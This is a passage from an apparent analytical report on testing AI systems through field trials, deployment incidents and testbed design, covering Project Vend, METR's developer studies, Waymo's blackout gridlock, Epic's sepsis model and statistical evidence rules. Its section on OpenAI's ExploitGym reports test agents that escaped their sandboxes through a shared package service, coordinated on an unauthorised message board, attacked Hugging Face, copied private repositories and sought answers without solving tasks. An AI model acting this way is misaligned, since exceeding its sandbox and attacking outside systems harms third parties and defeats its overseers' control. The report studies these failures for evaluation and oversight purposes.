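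Adding a second AI agent as chief executive to keep the first under control worked less well. The second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Two agents built on similar models may well share a tendency to be too accommodating.

Despite this progress, the shop could still do badly with different customers. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a version in the paper's newsroom had lost hundreds of dollars after journalists persuaded it to give away its stock.

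Andon Labs used what it had learned from the real shop to improve the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* (2025) includes suppliers who overcharge or mislead the agent, and customers who demand refunds. Combining the two methods this way is sensible, because the shop showed which interactions mattered and the simulation can repeat them cheaply with every new model. However, the simulation will still contain only the tricks its designers have thought of or seen.

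### METR's developers: a result that aged

Replacing the model in a shop takes a day, but measuring how the change affects people at work can take months. METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

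Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. Researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The mistaken belief may be the more lasting finding, because it concerns people's judgement rather than a particular model. It is a reason for caution about Penda's survey, in which every responding clinician with the tool said it had improved their care. The blinded ratings, which are much better evidence, also suggest that the tool improved care.

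The 19% figure soon became outdated. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For developers who had taken part before, AI appeared to reduce the time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but considered its own figures unreliable.

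The main reason was recruitment. Some developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do some of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and that AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others, saving 25% overall. If she withholds four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the study would include only six tasks, with an average saving of about 8%. That figure is accurate for those six tasks but understates the saving across all ten. Random assignment can't correct this, because she withholds the tasks before the researchers assign any.

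This bias is likely to grow as AI improves, because more people will refuse to work without it. A clinic that has relied on an AI assistant for two years, for example, would have difficulty finding doctors for a control group. The time spent on a single task also becomes harder to measure, because a developer who runs several AI agents at once may work on something else while waiting for them.

### Who pays, and how long the results take

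The published trials differ in how quickly they reported and in who stood to gain from the result.

| Trial | Who ran or funded it | Data collected | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot | NIST | Red teaming in September and October 2024 | November 2025 |
| Penda study | Penda Health and OpenAI | January to April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Second trial of AI Consult | Gates Foundation | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |
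| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | March and April 2025 | June 2025 |
| METR's first developer study | METR | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |

The two trials in which the model's developer took part appeared within about three months. The second trial of AI Consult took almost a year to appear, partly because it went through a journal, and by then OpenAI had released several stronger models. METR, an outside group, also published its first study quickly, but without waiting for peer review.

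Companies often have to be involved in field trials because they control the product, the users or the money. Their involvement is more of a concern when a trial confirms what they hoped than when they publish an embarrassing result, as Anthropic did. Readers also can't tell how many trials a company ran but never described. Registering each trial in advance would help, as it does in medicine.

Cost limits how often researchers can repeat a trial. METR's 246 tasks took roughly two hours each, so at $150 an hour the developers' pay alone came to about $74,000. Researchers also have to recruit again for each new trial, and as METR found, they may get different people.

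Results from one place also need adjusting before they apply to another. Raters judged that Penda's clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits, so a 16% relative reduction avoided one error in every 18 visits. In a clinic with an error rate of 10%, the same relative reduction would avoid one error in about every 63 visits. Unless the tool also gave fewer warnings, clinicians there would see many more warnings for each error avoided and might stop reading them sooner.

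## Deployed systems: failures that appeared outside the test

In a field trial, researchers decide how many people take part, for how long and under what conditions. Nobody controls all of these factors after deployment, so a system can fail in circumstances that no trial included. Driverless taxis in San Francisco and a sepsis alarm in US hospitals failed this way. OpenAI's test computers, which turned out to be a working system themselves, did too.

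### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation left about a third of San Francisco without power and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reproduces the mayor's texts to Waymo's chief executive. At 5:46 p.m. he wrote that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but almost two and a half hours later the mayor was still asking whether the cars were off the roads completely.

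Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage. Occasionally, a car sends a request for staff to confirm that it should go, and many of these requests arrived at once during the outage. Staff fell behind, and the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in the service, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

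The number of staff such a system keeps busy is

*staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60*

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 cars. Each car needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes a person two minutes to handle, so about 3.3 people are busy on average. If each car needs help six times an hour during a blackout, the average rises to 200.

Suppose the company has 20 people on duty, six times as many as it normally needs. Together they answer ten requests a minute, so they take 100 minutes to help all 1,000 cars. In that time each car drives for 8 minutes, gets help for 2 and waits for 90, so about 900 cars are waiting at any moment.

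A test with one car and one helper would not reveal this even in a complete blackout, because the helper would be busy for only 12 minutes an hour and the car would never wait. A test with 50 cars and one helper, the same ratio as in the full fleet, would reveal it only if the testers also made every car request help six times an hour. On an ordinary day, the 50 cars would make a total of five requests an hour, which the helper could easily handle.

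In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many requests its cars made, how many people were answering or how long the cars waited, so the real queue may have been much shorter than the invented one. But Waymo says it is changing the confirmations to match its current scale, which supports the same diagnosis. The weak point was the interface between cars and staff, which became apparent only when a large blackout affected a large fleet.

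Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a junction could mean moving particular cars first. This may be difficult for a company whose software and remote staff deal with each car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency planning. Fewer confirmation requests will shorten the queue, but the confirmations were there for safety, and Waymo gives no figures for how often one had prevented a mistake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup staff instead, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the invented example, that would mean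 keeping 200 people on call for an event that might happen once in several years, which may be why a company would rather change the software.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the patient-record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff of *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

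In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of this first version at the University of Michigan. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives their result as an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44. It also flagged about 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis.

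Staff would therefore have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The number of alerts per true case could be much higher, because the same patient can trigger alerts repeatedly. *Transforming sepsis management* puts that number at about 109.

Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

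Outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model disagreed with Epic's own tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three possible reasons. The developers had compared the model's predictions with labels that did not come from clinical criteria. The model did not transfer well between hospitals. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. If the order raises the score, the model appears to predict sepsis in a test on old records, but on the ward the alert comes after the doctor has acted.

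Much of this would have come to light without a sociotechnical testbed. An AUROC is calculated by comparing scores with patients' records, so Epic could have found the poor results by running ordinary model-level tests at more hospitals, with a clinical definition of sepsis. Those tests couldn't show whether staff respond to the alerts or whether patients benefit. In a study of a different system, TREWS, at five hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours. Response times weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the patients may explain part of this.

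In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it first.

| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per hospital visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
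| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for one case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so the second is clearly better. Epic's own figures were also roughly accurate this time. But the thresholds in the second row differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

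The last row reflects Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count. Patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count had no usable score, so the researchers left them out. At Michigan they were 30% of all cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches only 42% of the total. The same model is therefore more or less useful depending on how quickly a hospital takes and analyses blood.

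An AUROC per visit also overstates the performance of a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 at Emory when they counted each visit once, but only 0.76 when they counted each prediction separately. The per-visit measure can count a single high score at any time during the stay as a success, whereas staff have to deal with the alerts one by one.

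Testing a model that is already in use is also difficult because its alerts can affect the outcome it is meant to predict. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a body fluid culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then meet the definition because of the alert. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the hospitals introduced the second version, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

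Practice also changes slowly after bad results. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic.

### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each with one task and its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet.

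In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories.

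OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the isolation failed. Each sandbox was separate, but they all got software packages from one internal service, which had its own internet connection. Agents used this service first to leave messages for one another and then, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. The shared service connected every sandbox to the outside world, so the testbed extended well beyond the sandboxes themselves.

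Besides reaching Hugging Face, agents took over an application in July that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service. Earlier, in May, agents in unrelated OpenAI training work had used publicly exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

The test's design contributed to the attack. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents there soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They carried on because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack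 could not have improved their scores.

#### One agent and many

A tester who watched one agent could have seen part of the problem. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't complete a spreadsheet task offline tried to reach the internet through the same internal service. It failed, and on its own it might have kept failing.

A message board let agents share their findings and divide up the work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but gave the others useful information, which an agent working alone has no reason to do. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Others refused, and some objected on the board. As in the naming game, an agent's behaviour depended on what its peers had done.

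The size of the test mattered too, because a single agent can start a board. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would do so. A trial with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent, compared with 86% for a run with 20,000.

OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards in its customers' products to measure the models' maximum capabilities. After the incident, it found that putting the models in a product's software and system prompt could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that a scaffold can greatly change behaviour while the model stays the same. However, OpenAI's technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and the two passages that describe them name different products, ChatGPT and Codex. A hundredfold reduction may also leave a few agents that misbehave. If 10% of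 20,000 agents attacked other systems without the safeguards, a rate 100 times lower would still leave 20.

#### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team noticed agents messaging each other and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents overloaded the internal service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared a day later.

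The people running a testbed are therefore also part of it. OpenAI says that leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the messages were. The company had the information, but it had not reached the people who needed it.

OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It had not run this monitoring on the tests in question. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after it knew what had happened, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

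The independent review also has limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI agreed the questions with them, set the dates and could remove confidential information. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also drove about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they say they might have missed it.

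### What one incident can prove

A single incident can refute a claim that something won't happen. Nobody can now assume that a procedure for helping robotaxis will work in a large blackout just because it worked in small ones, or that agents in separate sandboxes will stay separate.

It is much harder to learn from an incident how often such failures occur. Estimating the rate of this failure requires counting how many times a large fleet has met a large blackout, and the December outage may be the only case so far. The more than 100 million driverless miles that Waymo cites don't provide that count. If there has been only one case, the gridlock is consistent with either a 5% or a 100% chance of gridlock in such a blackout.

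The Hugging Face figures have a similar problem. About 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands used the board, which is at most 6% if there were 20,000 or more. But most of these agents joined a board that others had already started, so their failures were not independent. Another run of the same size might produce no board, or one that attracts far more agents. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

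Known incidents are also a biased sample. Anyone with a phone can film a robotaxi stuck in a junction, but a missed case of sepsis may look like an ordinary death from infection. The Michigan researchers had to examine tens of thousands of hospital stays to measure how often Epic's model failed, and they published their results three years after Epic released it.

An incident also does not prove that a better testbed would have prevented it. The test with 50 cars and one helper is easy to design once we know about the queue, but before the blackout a designer would have had to choose it from a long list of tests for possible emergencies. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in San Francisco again, this time in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of battery power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*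 (2026). Better information about power cuts would not have helped. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which would at least test for one emergency before it happens.

By 27 June, OpenAI's alarm had already worked and staff had found its cause, but they lacked a clear rule for when to stop the run. A better test would not have solved that problem. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

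## Designing a testbed and stating what its results support

OpenAI's engineers had isolated each test computer but not the package service the computers shared, so the test extended further than anyone had planned. Designers need to decide where a testbed ends before they run it, based on the question they want to answer.

### The boundary and the context of use

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) lists what a designer should specify for a controlled test of an AI system, especially one that acts on the physical world. One item is the *experimental boundary*, which determines which parts of reality the test represents, which risks it contains, and what testers can change, record and stop. The designer also specifies the system under test, its environment, the conditions to vary, the measurements, the ways to intervene, the records to keep and the risk that remains.

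Singh and colleagues also propose a fixed form for reporting results. The tester states the testbed, the assumptions, the scenarios covered, the property the system showed in them, and the uncertainty of the result. The tester then adds that this "supports, but does not by itself prove" a claim about deployment. The form is meant to stop readers from filling gaps in a report with the most favourable assumptions.

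Engineers who simulate medical devices have had a similar method since 2018, when the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its V&V 40 standard. They begin with a question, such as whether a heart valve will crack, and a *context of use*, which is the simulation's role in answering it. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, the credibility a simulation needs depends on how much the decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose a simulation forecasts that specialists can cope with the extra referrals from a new AI assistant. A rough simulation is enough if managers use it only to choose which clinic starts first, and then check the waiting lists every week. They need a much more credible one if it is their only reason for cutting specialists' posts.

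The standard needs adapting for clinics. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, notes that it implicitly assumes a comparison with well-controlled bench tests, which can't be run on a waiting list. But managers can still follow its order of work by deciding how much evidence a decision requires before they collect any.

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense also says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output and developers keep changing the configuration. It therefore recommends that testers join while developers can still change both the system and the plan for using it. For example, showing a mock-up to twenty patients might reveal, months before a full trial would, that they overlook urgent advice on the screen.

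These ideas suggest a procedure:

1. Write down the decision, the question and the result that would change the decision.
2. Judge how far the decision will rely on this test and what a wrong answer would cost.
3. Draw the boundary, and for each part of the real system decide whether to use it, simulate it or leave it out.
4. Choose the number of people and the length of time to suit the way the effect arises.
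5. List the interfaces, reproduce their content and timing, and record what passes through them.
6. Write down in advance what each possible result would support, and under which assumptions.
7. Run the test, add detail until the answer stops changing, and compare it with field data.

### A triage assistant in twelve clinics

Suppose a group of twelve clinics wants to introduce an AI assistant that questions patients by text message and then recommends self-care, an appointment or an ambulance. If the patient comes in, the assistant gives the clinician a summary and may suggest a referral. The managers want to know whether patients will act on the advice, whether referrals will overload the specialists, and whether clinicians will lose skill over a year. (All the figures are invented.)

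| | Do patients act on the advice? | Do referrals overload specialists? | Does clinicians' skill decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Patients with symptoms, the finished product, the booking system | Past referral records, specialists' timetables | Clinicians, their daily work, the assistant |
| Simulated | Nothing that patients deal with | Referrals, queues, doctors' reaction to long waits | Test cases that clinicians solve unaided |
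| Left out | Specialists | Symptoms and conversations | Patients' later decisions, specialists' queues |
| People | 800 patients of two clinics | All referrals from twelve clinics, as entries in a program | 80 clinicians |
| Time | One week per patient | One simulated year | One real year |
| Main interface | From the screen to the patient's decision | From referral to appointment, and from waiting time back to the doctor | From the assistant's summary to the clinician's judgement |
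| Record | Advice shown, bookings, visits, a telephone call after a week | Length of each queue, week by week | Unaided accuracy at 0, 6 and 12 months, and when clinicians read the advice |

#### Patients' response

The first test needs real patients because following the advice may cost them a bus fare or a day's pay, and someone playing a patient wouldn't face that cost. It can leave out specialists, since patients decide whether to book an appointment long before they meet one.

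The testers randomly assign 400 patients to the assistant and 400 to the clinics' usual telephone nurse. Another nurse checks the advice in both groups and calls any patient it has put in danger. This protects patients but may make them trust the advice more, so both groups need the same check. If about half of each group follows the advice, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 7 percentage points.

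Urgent advice is harder to study. If only 20 of the 400 patients receive it and 16 of them follow it, the margin of error on that 80% is about 18 percentage points. The managers would need many more urgent cases to learn whether patients call an ambulance when the assistant tells them to. A good overall result would support the claim that patients of these two clinics follow the assistant's advice about as often as a nurse's, but it wouldn't show that the advice was right.

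#### Specialists' queues

The clinics share their specialists, so this test has to include all twelve. Suppose each clinic refers 8 patients a week, 96 in total, and the specialists have 100 appointments a week. If the assistant increases referrals by 10% in one clinic, the total rises to 96.8 and the specialists can still see everyone. If it increases them by 10% in all twelve, the total rises to 105.6, so the waiting list grows by 5.6 patients a week, or 291 in a year.

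A trial in one clinic would therefore miss the problem. A four-week trial in all twelve might miss it too, because it would add only about 22 patients to the list, and chance can easily change the number of referrals in four weeks by 20.

A simulation can cover a year in seconds. It doesn't have to include symptoms or conversations, but it does require an estimate of how much the assistant increases referrals. The patient trial provides some evidence, but with 400 patients in each group it couldn't distinguish a 10% rise from no change. The testers should therefore run the simulation with a range of increases. Their result supports a claim about how much waits will grow if referrals rise by a given amount and the specialists' timetable stays the same.

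#### Clinicians' skill

No simulation can currently answer the third question, because it would need as an input the rate at which clinicians lose skill, which is what the managers want to find out. Nobody knows how to compress the year into a shorter test, either.

The testers give the assistant to 40 randomly chosen clinicians immediately and to another 40 a year later. All 80 solve 50 written cases without help at the start, after six months and after twelve months. If a clinician's score typically shifts by about 9 points between tests for other reasons, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4 points. The study would detect a large decline but could miss a loss of 2 points.

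The testers also need to set and record whether clinicians read the assistant's opinion before forming their own, since the order may affect how much practice they get. The result would support a claim about these clinicians, this way of working and cases like those in the test. That support would be weaker if some of the second group refused to wait a year. METR had a similar problem with programmers who no longer wanted to work without AI.

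None of the three testbeds could replace another. The patient trial ends long before clinicians' skills could fade, the simulation contains no people who might ignore advice, and the skill study withholds the assistant from half the clinicians, which distorts the number of referrals. A single testbed for all three questions would need every clinic, patient and specialist for a year, which would be the same as deploying the assistant.

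### Adding detail until the answer stops changing

When engineers simulate the stress in a metal part, they divide the part into small pieces, then repeat the calculation with smaller pieces until the result barely changes. The clinics' testers can do something similar with the specialists' queue by adding one missing feature at a time.

| Version of the simulation (invented figures) | Longest wait after a year |
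|---|---|
| All specialists share one queue | 3 weeks |
| Dermatology has its own queue and gets all the extra referrals | 22 weeks |
| Doctors also refer 2% fewer patients to dermatology for each week of waiting | 12 weeks |
| Referrals also vary at random from week to week | 12 weeks |

Dermatology has 20 appointments a week and used to receive 19 referrals a week. With another 9.6 referrals a week, its list grows by 8.6 patients a week and reaches 447 after a year, which is 22 weeks of appointments. If the managers will accept a wait of at most six weeks, the first version would have persuaded them to go ahead, while the other three count against going ahead. The testers can stop adding detail when it no longer changes the decision, even if the figure still changes a little.

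The answer can also settle on the wrong value if every version leaves out the same thing. For example, patients whom doctors no longer refer to dermatology may keep coming back to the clinic, and none of the four versions includes these return visits. Similarly, a more detailed street map would not have revealed Waymo's queue of confirmation requests. The procedure therefore ends with field data.

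The testers first run the program on last year's referrals, without the assistant, and see whether it reproduces last year's waiting lists. This checks how the program models the queue, but not how it models the assistant's effect. Before introducing the assistant in two clinics, they write down a forecast of referrals for the first eight weeks and the largest error they will accept. If the error is larger than that, they need to find out why and forecast the next eight weeks. Adjusting the program until it fits the first eight weeks proves little, because a program with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data.

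### How many trials are enough

Averages are little help with rare failures, such as advice that dangerously delays treatment. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*, which gives *p ≈ 3 / n*

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule of three for drug trials with more than 30 patients. After 300 conversations without a dangerous failure, the managers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If the clinics handle 100,000 conversations a year, there could still be up to 1,000 dangerous recommendations. The bound is a maximum rather than an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to classify how common side effects are can make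 some of them look more frequent than they are.

The Department of Defense asks testers to check that a requirement allows a workable test programme, not only that it is testable in principle. The rule of three makes this easy to check. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 conversations takes 3,000 conversations without a failure, which a team of nurses could review. Showing a limit of one in ten million would take 30 million, which is too many for the team to review.

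Requiring a test with no failures also often rejects good systems. An assistant that fails in 0.5% of conversations is within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for tests that tolerate some failures. With these figures, a test needs about 3,100 conversations to have only a 5% chance of rejecting an assistant that fails 0.5% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that fails 1% of the time.

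Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their figures. To show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death:

*3 / 275 million miles ≈ 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles*

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. One death during that driving would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

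Showing an improvement on human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND Corporation estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, but criticises such estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Fleets have grown since then, but even 100 million miles without a death would rule out only rates above 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human benchmark of 1.09.

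### When a clean record proves little

The rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have corrected the result by weighting the accuracy for each animal by its share of the real population.

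Weighting can't help with cases the test left out. Suppose 3,000 test conversations, all with adults fluent in English, contain no dangerous failure. The rule gives a bound of 0.1%. But in the clinics, a fifth of patients use translation software, and the assistant fails dangerously in 2% of their conversations. The overall rate is then at least 0.4%, four times the bound. Testing another million conversations with fluent speakers would not reveal these failures.

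Testers should therefore calculate the bound for each group that matters. If 60 of the 3,000 conversations concern children, the bound for children is 5%, however low the overall bound is. Averages can also hide unequal protection. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train's detector meets its overall limit for missing people on the track but misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers get their 3,000 conversations by running 30 scripts a hundred times each, they learn a lot about those scripts, but their effective sample of patients is closer to 30, which gives a bound of 10%. If reviewers notice only half of the dangerous failures, the bound doubles to *6 / n*.

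### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The managers now have several kinds of evidence and one decision to make. An *assurance case* sets out the claims behind the decision, with the evidence and assumptions for each, and says what would reopen it. Suppose the simulation has persuaded the clinics to add nine dermatology appointments a week. Their case might then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Reopen the claim if |
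|---|---|---|---|
| Patients follow the advice as often as a nurse's | Trial with 800 patients | Patients of the other ten clinics behave similarly | The wording or screens change, or a clinic with different patients joins |
| Specialists can handle the referrals | Simulation, eight weeks of field data | Dermatology keeps its extra appointments | Referrals rise by more than 10% |
| Fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 ends in dangerous advice | 3,000 reviewed conversations without one | The sample matches the clinics' patients | The model or its prompts change, or a serious failure occurs |
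| Clinicians keep their skill | None until the first follow-up test | The test cases resemble real ones | Scores fall by more than 4 points |

The last column makes monitoring part of the case. A dashboard showing a 15% rise in referrals is of little use unless people have already agreed how to respond, as OpenAI's unheeded alarm shows.

Singh and colleagues combine such evidence by grading each necessary kind of support as strong, moderate, weak or absent, then giving the overall claim the lowest of those grades. They apply this rule to a program that detects attacks on a water-treatment testbed with real pumps, sensors and controllers. The evidence is strong in six respects, but nobody has shown that the program works at another plant or against other attacks. They therefore grade the claim that it will protect a real plant as weak, and making the testbed more realistic wouldn't raise the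 grade.

By this rule, the clinics cannot yet support the claim that the assistant can run for a year without making care worse, because they have no evidence on skill. They can still adopt a narrower claim, for example by approving the assistant for six months, treating skill as an open risk, and deciding again after the first follow-up test.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic and doesn't account for how several modest pieces of evidence can reinforce one another. It also depends heavily on someone's judgment about which kinds of support are necessary. Singh and colleagues would take these from an industry standard where one exists, and admit that the verdict is easier to dispute where none does. But the rule prevents a large trial of one question from making up for missing evidence on another.

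### What monitoring data can measure

The clinics will collect a lot of data once the assistant is in use, and some of it will be misleading. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that people often treat records kept for regulators or day-to-day monitoring as if they were designed to compare systems. For example, California made companies report how often their self-driving test cars disengaged from automated driving. A company that tests on harder roads may report more disengagements even if its cars are better. Federal crash reports don't adjust for how far each company's cars drive.

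The same thing could happen in the clinics. Suppose one clinic records 12 complaints about the assistant in 6,000 conversations, and another records 4 in 1,000. The second clinic has twice the complaint rate. Even that rate may not reflect safety, because a patient who wrongly stayed at home and recovered has no reason to complain, and one clinic may make complaining easier.

Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators write an *evaluation contract* before anybody interprets the data. In it they specify the quality they want to judge, the number of opportunities for failure, the users and conditions the claim covers, how events are recorded, and who controls the data. Lin and colleagues add that the company running a system usually has both the best data and an interest in the result. They cite a comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers over 7.14 million miles, which depended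 on mileage that only Waymo could supply.

The paper proposes a way of reasoning but doesn't test it, so it provides no evidence that a written contract leads to better conclusions. There is still a good case for writing one early, because if the clinics don't count conversations from the first day, they may never be able to reconstruct the number.

### Independent certification

A clinic group without the staff for all this might prefer to buy an assistant that someone else has certified. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose that independent bodies certify deployed systems, not models, and award higher tiers for evidence that people benefit. They compared ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and a Swiss consumer label, and found none that requires such evidence. They expect buyers to drive adoption, as happened with SOC 2, a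 voluntary data security audit that many companies now require of suppliers.

Their choice of what to test is sound, but their answer to the feasibility objection is weaker. They say that leading AI companies already produce much of the evidence, including pre-release evaluations and monitoring logs, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify it. But they argue in the same paper that current evaluations mostly measure the model in isolation. An AI company has no records of the clinics' waiting lists or of how well the clinics' doctors diagnose unaided.

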